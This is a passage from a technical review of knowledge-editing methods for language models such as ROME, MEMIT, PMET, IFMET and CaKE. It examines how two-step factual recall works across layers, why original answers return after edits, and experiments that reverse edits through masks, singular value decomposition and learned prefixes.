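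To read a hidden state, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into another prompt and lets the model describe in words what it represents. This can find entities in early layers that the logit lens misses. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for prompts that the model answered correctly:

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, at the end of the first step | Final answer, at the last position |
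|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at an earlier layer than the final answer on average. These averages leave out many prompts, because the bridge entity was detectable in 46% to 75% of them and the final answer in 71% to 86%. The order is less clear at the last position, where the bridge entity's average first layer was later than the answer's in three of the six models, though those two averages cover different sets of prompts.

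MLP layers promoted the answer at the last position more often than attention did. Biran and colleagues counted how many prompts had the predicted word as the top word in a layer's output. For correctly answered prompts, this ranged from 17.6% for MLP layers and 9.7% for attention in LLaMA 3 8B to 68.5% and 28.8% in LLaMA 2 13B. Attention heads therefore write the answer in some cases, and the authors expect that pathways exist besides the one they describe.

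They also studied prompts that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They took a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of these prompts, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on the improvement, because they tried every pair and counted any success.

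The result suggests that later layers lack some facts that earlier layers hold, which limits how often the later layers could restore an original answer. If the later layers never held the official language of France, the edited model would probably give a wrong answer other than "French".

### Later MLP layers at the last position

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, looked more closely at the second step in GPT-J. They took their facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests edited models on questions that chain two to four facts. Each question comes with edits to one or more of its facts, and the model should give the answer that follows from the edited chain.

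In logit lens measurements at the last position, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject directly, information about the subject had no comparable peak at that position.

They then altered the state at the last position so that the bridge entity's tokens had the lowest possible score. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer, while doing the same for an unrelated word had no clear effect. This is evidence that the model uses the bridge entity in those layers.

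A second version of the test changed only the MLP output and had an effect in layers 17 to 21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers retrieve the fact. This evidence is weaker, because they read the answer from the same output they had altered. An MLP layer that used "France" as a key would receive it in its input, so changing the input would be a more direct test. They also focused on MLP layers, because earlier work had found one-step recall there, and did not compare them with attention.

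*CaKE* provides further evidence that the second step runs at the last position, because it replaced the bridge entity there with a different one. For example, if the question asks for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such replacements changed the answer as expected in 85.4% of cases in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second step therefore works on whatever entity is represented at that position, although this test also doesn't separate the effect of heads from that of MLP layers.

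### Original answers and other wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues used PMET to edit MLP layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and compared two groups of about 300 two-step questions. The model gave the new answer to 64.3% of the questions when the edited fact came first in the chain, but to 2.9% when it came second.

Those figures don't show what the model answered instead, but another test, on 3,000 MQuAKE questions, counts new and original answers separately. The table also includes IFMET, the editing method Zhang and colleagues propose, which edits later layers as well.

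| Position of the edited facts in the chain | Model | New answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unedited | 6.0% | 38.4% |
| Start | PMET | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| Start | IFMET | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Middle | Unedited | 16.9% | 35.9% |
| Middle | PMET | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| Middle | IFMET | 15.3% | 34.3% |
| End | Unedited | 7.0% | 44.3% |
| End | PMET | 6.5% | 41.9% |
| End | IFMET | 33.4% | 24.3% |

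The clearest evidence of reversion in two-step recall comes from questions that need the edited fact in the second step. After editing with PMET, the model gave the original answer to these questions nearly as often as it had before the edit, and the new answer no more often than before. On a related set of questions, PMET succeeded on 88.2% of direct prompts about the edited facts, so the edits themselves mostly worked.

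However, not all of the wrong answers after PMET edits were reversions. Accuracy was 6.5%, and about 52% of answers were neither the new nor the original one, compared with about 49% before the edit. GPT-J often fails these questions with or without an edit, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not separate those failures from reversions.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Zhang and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages a model to write out intermediate steps, but GPT-J edited with PMET still gave the original answer to 43.2% of the questions whose second fact had been edited. If GPT-J had written "France" as a step, the edit in layers 3 to 8 should have applied to that word. GPT-J may not have followed the prompt, or the edit may have been too weak in the longer text, but the scores don't show which.

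### Answers that come from the edit itself

Some failures happen because the edit is too strong. Yao and colleagues changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and then asked for the currency and the capital of his home country. The edited model answered "China" both times. A mover head that had extracted the answer to the second step before the edit now extracted "China".

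This failure isn't a reversion, because the original answers would have been the currency and capital of France. The edit had reached the later heads, and its signal replaced the information that the second step needed. The paper gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common this is.

He and colleagues measured a similar effect with ROME in GPT-J. They took the questions that the model answered correctly when they excluded the new answer to the first step, and measured the share it got wrong without that exclusion. The share was 29.8% after edits at layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers at once, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

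They also found that the original answer remained among the ten most probable words in 46% of cases after an edit. They see this as a sign that ROME adds a competing signal without erasing the old knowledge. This evidence is weak, since a model asked for a capital may rank several well-known capitals highly whatever it has stored about the country. The figure also does not show how often the original answer came first.

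### Editing later layers

If the second step uses later MLP layers, moving the edit up should help with second-step facts and hurt first-step facts. He and colleagues tested this with 240 first-step edits and 359 second-step edits. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Layer that ROME edited | Two-step question, first fact edited | Two-step question, second fact edited | Direct question about the second fact |
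|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 72.1 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 28.1 |

After an edit at layer 5, the model correctly answered about 80% of direct questions about the second fact but only 4% of the two-step questions that depended on it. As expected, editing at layer 20 instead raised the two-step score to 10%, but the direct score was much lower. The two-step improvement is small, so neither layer works well alone.

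He and colleagues then made the same edit at layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20, which raised accuracy on questions that depended on the second fact to 39.8%. Specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% with layer 5 alone to 17.0%, so some of the two-step gain may come from models giving the new answer too readily, without working out the bridge entity.

IFMET is more selective. It first edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with an ordinary prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last position with a two-step prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Both edits change only MLP weights.

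For edited facts at the end of a chain, IFMET raised the share of new answers from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4% and cut the share of original answers from 41.9% to 24.3%. It did not help with mid-chain edits unless the prompt also encouraged intermediate steps. *ACE*, a 2026 method that edits neuron pathways across layers, addresses the same weakness. Its causal analysis found that existing methods fail most severely when the edited fact concerns an implied subject in the middle of a chain.

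To find out why IFMET works, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of it at a time. They used a smaller set of questions on which PMET scored 15.9%:

- The full method scored 28.4%.
- With ordinary prompts in place of two-step prompts for the later layers, it scored 17.7%.
- With two-step prompts but no edits to later layers, it scored 15.1%.

The gain therefore depends on both the later layers and the two-step prompts. This is evidence that these layers matter for the second step, but not that they stored the original fact, because Hase and colleagues found that an edit can work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. The two-step edit prompts also use the same types of relation as MQuAKE, so some of the gain may come from their similarity to the test questions.

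### CaKE: training the fact into the reasoning path

CaKE, short for Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing, starts from the diagnosis that most editing methods place the new fact in too narrow a range of layers. *CaKE* describes an edited MLP layer with one formula:

`output(x) = W x + G(x) · δ(x)`

Here W x is the original output, δ(x) is the change that the edit makes, and G(x) is a gate that is 1 when the input matches the edited entity and 0 otherwise. G(x) is a simplified version of β in the ROME formula, because β can also take values in between.

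According to this diagnosis, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit activate their edits in early layers, so they miss an entity that appears only in later layers. WISE adds a second set of weights to a late MLP layer and uses them when the input matches an edit. But if the model completes the first step before that layer, the second step may already have used the old fact.

A test of edits at each step of the chain gave these accuracies, in percent:

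| Method | LLaMA3-8B, first step edited | LLaMA3-8B, second step edited | Qwen2.5-7B, first step edited | Qwen2.5-7B, second step edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE | 49.9 | 67.4 | 8.3 | 33.6 |

The differences all have the predicted sign, but ROME's difference in Qwen is only about two points. ROME also did badly when the edited fact came first, where the gate should open normally. The timing of the second step can't explain those failures, which may be due more to the crowding-out that He and colleagues measured.

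CaKE does not calculate a weight change from a key and a value. It fine-tunes the model on text about the new fact, using LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It adds these matrices to the MLP layers throughout the model. For an edit that makes a fictional PersonX a citizen of Japan, the training text has three parts:

- Plain statements of the fact and paraphrases of them.
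- Tasks that introduce the subject indirectly. For example, the text gives three people clothes of different colours, PersonX's being green, and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to find PersonX first and then recall the new fact, which should push it into later layers.
- Tasks that use the new fact as an intermediate result. For example, the text says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows PersonX's country of citizenship.

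The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training text does not teach the model other facts that could help it on the test questions. Another language model, GLM-4-plus, generated the tasks from templates for each type of relation.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-step questions. MQuAKE-CF uses invented changes to facts, and MQuAKE-T uses facts that changed over time. The IFMET results come from a reimplementation by the *CaKE* team, who did not have the original code.

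| Method | LLaMA3-8B, CF | LLaMA3-8B, T | Qwen2.5-7B, CF | Qwen2.5-7B, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 10.1 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 | 36.5 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 46.1 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| LoRA on plain statements | 27.6 | 66.0 | 24.9 | 28.6 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 81.4 | 61.4 | 87.8 |

CaKE had the highest score in every column. MEMIT answered 76.3% of the separate one-step questions correctly for MQuAKE-CF in LLaMA3-8B, so its low scores do not mean that its edits failed. LoRA on plain statements answered 66.0% correctly, compared with 90.6% for CaKE, so part of CaKE's lead over LoRA in that model may come from learning the single facts better.

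The comparison is cleaner on LLaMA3-70B, where both LoRA methods answered about 93% of the one-step questions for MQuAKE-CF, but CaKE scored 65.4% on the multi-step questions and plain LoRA 53.2%. Because the two methods were about equally accurate on single facts, the 12-point gap is good evidence that the indirect tasks help the model use the new fact. The results also suggest that much of the problem disappears when a large model learns plain statements through changes spread over many layers. The 70B comparison did not include MEMIT or the other methods that edit a few layers.

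CaKE reports only accuracy, so its lead over MEMIT could come from fewer original answers, fewer unrelated errors, or both. Its introduction describes edited models that still answer "Washington D.C." after an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. But in its later case study of the same question, the MEMIT model answers "Moscow", the AlphaEdit model "Birmingham" and the plain LoRA model "not known", none of which is the original answer.

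The experiments checked for side effects with four general benchmarks, on which CaKE scored close to the unedited models. Such benchmarks do not measure specificity. The paper leaves chain-of-thought reasoning and a detailed study of the relation information for future work.

### What else could bring the answer back

Leaving the original answer out of the prompt rules out literal copying, but the model can still answer by association. If it links Victor Hugo directly with French, it can answer correctly without recalling the official language of France. Editing that fact would not affect the link, so the model would still answer French without a second lookup.

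Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the two steps as a single combined relation, but their count of original answers does not separate these cases from real two-step recall. Yao and colleagues saw a possible sign of combined relations in unedited models, which could answer some two-step questions without the words for the first step. Biran and colleagues filtered out such cases.

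CaKE partly addresses this objection with a test on questions that LLaMA3-8B could answer without the words for the first relation. After AlphaEdit changed the fact in the first step, about 65% of the answers followed the edit, so the model often worked through the bridge entity even when the prompt seemed to allow a shortcut. However, the test didn't edit the second fact, where early MLP edits do worst, so reversions after those edits could still come from direct associations.

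Most evidence suggests that later MLP layers at the last position perform the second step. In all six models that Biran and colleagues tested, MLP layers promoted the answer more often than attention did, and both IFMET and CaKE improved two-step answers by changing MLP layers alone. Attention heads still have to carry the bridge entity to the last position, and some may also write the answer. For instance, an extraction head whose weights map "France" to "French" could write the answer from the state at "born".

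Zhang and colleagues traced recall in the unedited model and counted original answers in the edited one, so the link between the two is an inference. A direct test would remove the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 at the last position in the edited model, then do the same for the attention heads, and compare how often the model still gives the original answer.

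## Experiments that undo edits

Prefixes and two-step questions bring the original answer back on some prompts. Other experiments try to reverse an edit on the edit prompt itself, by removing some of the edited weights or by adding a learned prefix to every prompt. If the original answer returns, the edited model still held enough information to produce it. In the most detailed of these experiments, Holmov and colleagues concluded that attention, which could bypass an edit to recall the original fact, is also what makes the edit work.

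### One mask for many edits

Each ROME edit concerns a different fact, so one might expect each to depend on different weights. To test this, Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and kept the edited matrix W' from each. They then trained one mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the matrix, and multiplied every edited matrix by it, entry by entry:

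`W_masked = W' ⊙ K`

In the mask, a one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. Deleting a weight removes its original value along with whatever the edit added, so masking is not the same as subtracting the edit.

During training, each fact ran through the model with its own edited matrix while everything except the mask stayed fixed. The mask therefore had to work for all the edits at once. With their settings filled in, the loss was

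`loss = c·KL + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log p(o) − log p(o*)])`

- KL measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from those of the unedited model, and c is a constant.
- s is the share of weights that the mask deletes. The term costs nothing until s passes 10%.
- The last term costs nothing once the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one, because a gap of 3 in log probability is a factor of about 20.

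The mask was tested on 1,700 other facts from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were edited at once, and a mask was trained on only the last edited layer and tested on 1,000 different facts.

The reversal rate is the share of edits after which the masked model finds the original answer more probable than the new one. The top-word match is the share for which its most probable next word is the same as the unedited model's. Before masking, the reversal rate was at most 1.7% for ROME and 7.2% for MEMIT. On unseen facts, the masks gave these results:

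| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Reversal rate | Top-word match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask could not have stored the answers to these facts, because they were not in its training data. It also reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations absent from that data. This is good evidence that ROME edits have something in common.

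The scores are weaker evidence that the model recovered knowledge. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045, so the reversal rate can include cases where the model gave both answers very low probability. The top-word match is stricter, but it also counts cases where the model returns to an output that was wrong before the edit.

The mask had a mixed effect on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. One edit had raised it to almost 22 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. In LLaMA-3.2, however, MEMIT edits raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

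### What the mask deletes

If the mask worked by cancelling the edit, it should delete the weights that ROME changed most, but Holmov and colleagues found that only 18% of the deleted weights had large updates. In GPT-2 XL, the average update size was 1.85 at deleted positions, compared with 18.47 overall. The deletions were concentrated in a few output dimensions, and the most affected one lost 74.6% of its weights.

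Simpler rules had to delete far more weights. A rule that deletes the weights with the largest updates had to remove about 30% of the matrix to reverse 90% of edits, and rules that delete whole rows or columns had to remove 90% to 100% of it.

The mask therefore seems to counteract the edit rather than remove it. Deleting an old weight also changes the layer's output, and training can produce a set of deletions whose combined effect opposes the edit's signal. That would explain why ROME had hardly changed so many of the deleted weights.

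A later paper, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It applies the same mask-training method to five editing techniques (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME). The top-word match ranged from 62% to 83% across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, so the approach works beyond ROME and MEMIT. However, all five techniques compute their keys and values as MEMIT does, which may explain what their edits have in common.

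They then applied the masks to unedited models. In GPT-2 XL, the share of facts the model recalled fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which technique the mask came from. The loss was smaller in GPT-J (from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9%), and Llama-3-8B changed little. At least in GPT-2 XL, the masks delete weights that help with ordinary recall, so they do not simply uncover old knowledge that the edit had hidden.

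### Blocking new edits

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while they made new ROME edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and the drop was similar across relations. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed and that ROME cannot easily bypass them.

"Necessary" is too strong, since 38% of the edits still worked. Part of the drop may come from the ROME formula, which chooses W' so that the full matrix returns exactly v* for the key k*. If the mask stays in place after the update, the masked matrix returns something else, and deleting any large set of weights would weaken the edit to some degree. Random masks of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to this mask, but the experiment did not test them.

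### Over-attention as the mechanism

Holmov and colleagues propose that edits work through over-attention, in which attention from the edited subject contributes too much in later layers. To test this, they used the logit lens to split an answer's score into contributions from each attention and MLP layer, then averaged these contributions over 1,000 facts.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited MLP layer's contribution from a baseline of 0.13 to 4.55, and attention contributions jumped in the layers after it. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, and attention contributions jumped much later, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT spread smaller signals over several layers but produced a similar late rise in attention, in layers 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and 17 to 22 of LLaMA-3.2.

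The MLP layers after the edit behaved much the same way for the new answer as for the original one. Holmov and colleagues interpret this to mean that these layers still process the original knowledge while attention promotes the new answer. With the mask in place, the attention peaks shrank or disappeared and the later MLP layers changed little in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited model also had an MLP peak in layers 20 to 22, which the mask removed. Holmov and colleagues attribute that peak to the attention just before it.

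These measurements show that late attention contributes to the new answer's score, but not that attention behaves abnormally. The mask acts on an MLP matrix, so if it weakens the signal at its source, the later heads have less to carry and contribute less, even if they work exactly as they did before the edit.

The name "over-attention" suggests that heads attend more to the subject. A head's logit contribution can't establish this, because the contribution also depends on what the head reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head attends to "France" with weight 0.3 and adds 0.1 to the score of "Lyon". If an edit makes the Lyon signal in the hidden state at "France" 35 times as strong, the head adds 3.5 with the same attention weight, ignoring the model's rescaling of the state.

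### Carrying the edit and getting around it

On this account, attention supports the edit, while in explanations of reversion it restores the original answer. Xie and colleagues found late heads that promote the original answer when a prefix names it, whereas Holmov and colleagues found that late attention promotes the new answer on plain prompts.

The two findings are compatible because a layer has many heads, and each adds whatever it reads. Heads that read the edited state at "France" carry the edit, which is the β·E term in the formula for the gap between the two answers. Heads that have their own France–Paris mapping, or that read "Paris" from a prefix, work against the edit. The balance between the two groups can vary by prompt.

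An edit can make the original answer much less likely without suppressing it. If Paris keeps a score of 7.5 and the edit raises Lyon from 4 to 12, the probability of Paris falls sharply even though no component has stopped promoting it. A drop in probability is therefore not enough to support the stronger claim that over-attention suppresses the original answer.

Results for GPT-2 XL after MEMIT edits conflict. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited MLP layers contributed more to the original answer than before the edit, whereas Cao and colleagues measured a fall in contributions to that answer in the middle layers. Neither group ablated individual heads to see whether the original answer's score depends on the new signal.

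### Attention drift and other facts

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights. They studied a different failure, in which a model gives the new answer to questions that the edit should not affect. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also place the Pyramids in New York.

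The experiments used 1,683 facts and two tests. The relation test asks something else about the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. The distraction test states the edited fact and then asks about another subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". Each score is the share of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit's new answer. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the relation score fell from 79.73% to 11.94% and the distraction score from 61.99% to 30.42%. The standard specificity score hardly changed, because its prompts don't mention the edited subject.

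To find the source of these errors, Wang and colleagues copied internal outputs from the edited model into the unedited one, six layers at a time. The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer on the distraction test by 5.26 percentage points. Copying only MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, mainly near the edited layer, and copying only attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points, mainly at the last position in the middle and upper layers. The MLP and attention effects add up to more than the total because they overlap, which is expected if attention passes on what the edited MLP layer wrote.

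Next they measured how much each head's attention weights changed after the edit, which they call attention drift. The more the weights drifted, the more probable the wrong answer was, with a correlation of 0.49 on the distraction test and 0.62 on the relation test. Of three narrower measures of drift, the change in the most affected head's attention to the last token of the edited subject, taken in each layer, tracked the errors best on both tests (0.55 and 0.53). The size of the change in the hidden state correlated much more weakly with the errors (0.01 and 0.31).

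Drift and errors could be correlated simply because stronger edits cause both. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one test and by 89.6% on the other. Because this patch changes where heads attend and leaves the edited MLP layer as it is, it provides causal evidence that the logit contributions could not. However, the tests covered facts that the edit should have left alone, and Wang and colleagues did not report how the patch affected the edited fact itself.

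### Restraining the heads that drift

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for v*, the output that the edited MLP layer should give:

`v* = argmin [ L(z) + γ · Σ KL(A_before ‖ A_after) ]`

L(z) is the method's usual objective, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and A is a head's attention distribution at the last position. The sum covers only heads that attend to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. SADR leaves the attention matrices unchanged and changes the vector written into the MLP layer so that it draws less attention.

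The table shows scores in percent. Paraphrase is the share of reworded prompts on which the new answer beats the original.

| Model | Method | Paraphrase | Relation test | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 17.70 | 79.73 | 61.99 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.58 | 11.94 | 30.42 |
| GPT-J | ROME + SADR | 96.36 | 27.75 | 49.35 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95.47 | 25.78 | 38.00 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT + SADR | 93.21 | 34.68 | 47.35 |
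| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 9.48 | 92.66 | 64.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.52 | 29.38 | 52.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME + SADR | 96.90 | 47.67 | 58.51 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Unedited | 17.64 | 83.76 | 58.34 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 98.75 | 15.11 | 8.84 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME + SADR | 96.13 | 34.89 | 34.95 |

The paper's second set of MEMIT scores for GPT-J is identical to a Llama-3-8B row and is probably a copying error.

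SADR helped in every setting shown, although relation scores stayed far below those of unedited models. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. Restraining every head gave worse results than restraining only the selected ones, so some attention drift seems to be harmless or useful.

The paraphrase scores fell by only two or three points, but in GPT-J, adding SADR to ROME lowered the average probability of the new answer on paraphrases from 76.93% to 53.73%. Edits evidently get some of their strength from the extra attention, and a weaker edit has a smaller margin against reversion. Wang and colleagues did not test SADR on prefixes that bring the original answer back.

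### Do edits need the extra attention?

An appendix experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing over-attention as a mechanism. They applied ROME to a GPT-2 model for 100 facts but stopped the optimizer from improving v* through attention weights. The optimization could still change what heads read from the subject, but it no longer favored values of v* that made them attend to the subject more.

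The results fell into two groups of roughly equal size. For about half of the facts, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%, and for the rest it often stayed low. The table compares the two groups:

| Facts | Method | New answer beats original | Same on paraphrases | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to edit | ROME | 100.0% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Easy to edit | ROME, attention route blocked | 100.0% | 91.0% | 40.3% |
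| Hard to edit | ROME | 98.4% | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| Hard to edit | ROME, attention route blocked | 71.4% | 77.2% | 37.7% |

All the easy edits and most of the hard ones passed, whereas most edits should have failed if they worked only by drawing extra attention. Ordinary ROME also caused more drift on facts that were harder to edit this way, with a correlation of 0.748. The most likely explanation is that ROME adds extra attention where a stronger signal in the subject's state is not enough.

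Attention weights could still have changed as a side effect of the new vector, so the test does not measure edits with no attention drift at all. It does count against the claim that edits in general need extra attention, though attention still carries the new answer to the last position in the easy cases.

### Recovery that the formula guarantees

ROME and MEMIT only add an update Δ to the old matrix W, so anyone who knows Δ can subtract it and restore the old model exactly. Whatever the edited model answers, the sum still contains everything W encoded about the original fact. The open question is how easily someone who does not know Δ can separate it from W.

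In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without any training. They split the edited weight matrix W' into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues had applied to attention heads. A ROME update is a large rank-one matrix, so it should be among the largest pieces of W'. Youssef and colleagues removed the largest pieces and kept the rest.

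In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had a similarity of 0.98 to ROME's actual update, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The figure was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in LLaMA-3-8B, where the edit was spread over several pieces. The reversal rates, from 310 single edits, follow the same pattern. Here a reversal means that the next word matches the unedited model's output:

| Model | Reversed, largest piece removed | Reversed, best setting | Still gives the new answer, best setting |
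|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 pieces) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 pieces) | 2.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 pieces) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 pieces) | 26.1% |

This is cleaner evidence than the mask because the procedure does not use the original answers, the edit or the old weights. So the original output must come from what is left of the edited matrix or from the rest of the model.

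However, the output does not have to be a fact. For "Last Comic Standing was released on", the unedited GPT-2 XL continued with "DVD in the US on", and the reversed model gave the same words. This counts as a reversal but doesn't indicate whether the model knew who broadcast the show. In another case, the original output placed National Highway 45 in Georgia and the reversed model placed it in Mexico.

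The method removes all the edits in a matrix together. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits. They trained a gate between 0 and 1 for each entry of the singular vectors with the largest singular values, using the model with those vectors removed as a rough target. A penalty discouraged changes at tokens other than the last subject token.

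On ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, this preserved the edited model's output for 74% of the facts that were meant to stay edited, compared with 21% when Jiang and colleagues removed the pieces entirely. A baseline that edits the model again preserved 85%. They conclude that edits occupy partly separate entries when there are not too many of them. This qualifies the idea of a common mechanism, because edits can share a weakness that one mask exploits and still be distinct enough to remove separately.

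### Recovery with the weights left alone

Baser and colleagues showed that the original output can also return without any change to the edited weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns 16 input vectors and places them before every prompt. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts, rewarding the original answer and agreement with the unedited model, and tested them on 1,000 others. The edited model's top word matched the unedited model's on 80.07% of the test facts, averaged over three models and five editing techniques. A version that used ordinary text tokens instead of vectors reached 49.0%.

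The claim that the prefix recovers 80.07% of edited facts is overstated. The unedited GPT-2 XL recalled only 21.7% of the facts in the recall test, yet recovery scores for its edited versions were between 72% and 80%, so many of the recovered outputs were probably not correct answers. The prefix also raised recall in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so some of its effect comes from prompting the model to state facts at all.

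Their internal measurements help explain the recovery. In MEMIT-edited models, they multiplied the update by the key at the last subject token to measure how much the edit writes there. The learned prefix cut this amount by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama-3-8B. The edited weights had not changed, so the key must have moved away from the one the edit was built for. In ROME's formula, this is a fall in β.

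With the edit mostly switched off, the edited model behaved almost like the unedited one. When both models received the prefix, the similarity between their final states at the last position was about 0.99, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 when neither received it. The original answer also gained probability at about the same layers in both models.

As with other reversions, β can fall without a second recall path. But the drop in signal doesn't fully explain the recovery, because the signal fell by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism, and that recovering an output does not prove that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place.

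### In the edited layer or elsewhere

All these methods leave most of the old matrix in place. The mask keeps more than 84% of the edited layer's weights, removing the largest singular components keeps all the smaller ones, and the prefix changes no weights. When the original answer returns, it could come from the old weights in the edited layer, from other MLP layers, or from attention heads. "The original fact survives" could describe any of these cases, but only the last two would involve recall paths that the edit missed.

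Holmov and colleagues found that pruning rules that removed whole rows or columns had to remove 90% to 100% of the matrix to undo the edits. They either reset the removed weights to their old values or set them to zero. If that figure holds for zeros, the original answer beat the new one about nine times in ten in models whose edited layer had almost no weights left. The rest of the model would then be enough to favour the original answer, at least over a false alternative that it had no tendency to prefer before the edit.

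A model that has lost the fact may still prefer Paris to Lyon because Paris is the more common answer to questions about capitals, so ranking the original answer above one false answer is weak evidence of recall. A stricter test would replace the edited layer's output at the last subject token with its average over other subjects, in both the edited and the unedited model, and check whether the original answer is still the top word. If it is, researchers could ablate late attention heads and later MLP layers in turn to see which of them supply it. If it is not, the fact depended on the edited layer, and the reversal methods recovered it from information that remained in that layer's weights after the ROME or MEMIT update.

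## PMET optimizes attention states but updates only MLP weights

PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer) changes only MLP weights, though descriptions often present it as a method that edits attention. *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for target outputs for attention and the MLP layer at the same time, then discards the attention target and uses the MLP target to update the same matrices that MEMIT updates. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that PMET includes attention in the optimization "but only edits the FFN weights".

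Because PMET updates only MLP weights, it can affect reversion only through a better or stronger MLP edit. An attention head that maps "France" to "Paris" in its own weights keeps that mapping.

### Why the search includes attention

The hidden state that MEMIT optimizes at layer 8 of GPT-J is the sum of the hidden state from layer 7 and layer 8's attention and MLP outputs. Li and colleagues object that MEMIT then sets the target for the MLP weights from the change in this whole sum, which includes information that the MLP layer doesn't need. A target for the MLP output alone should be more precise.

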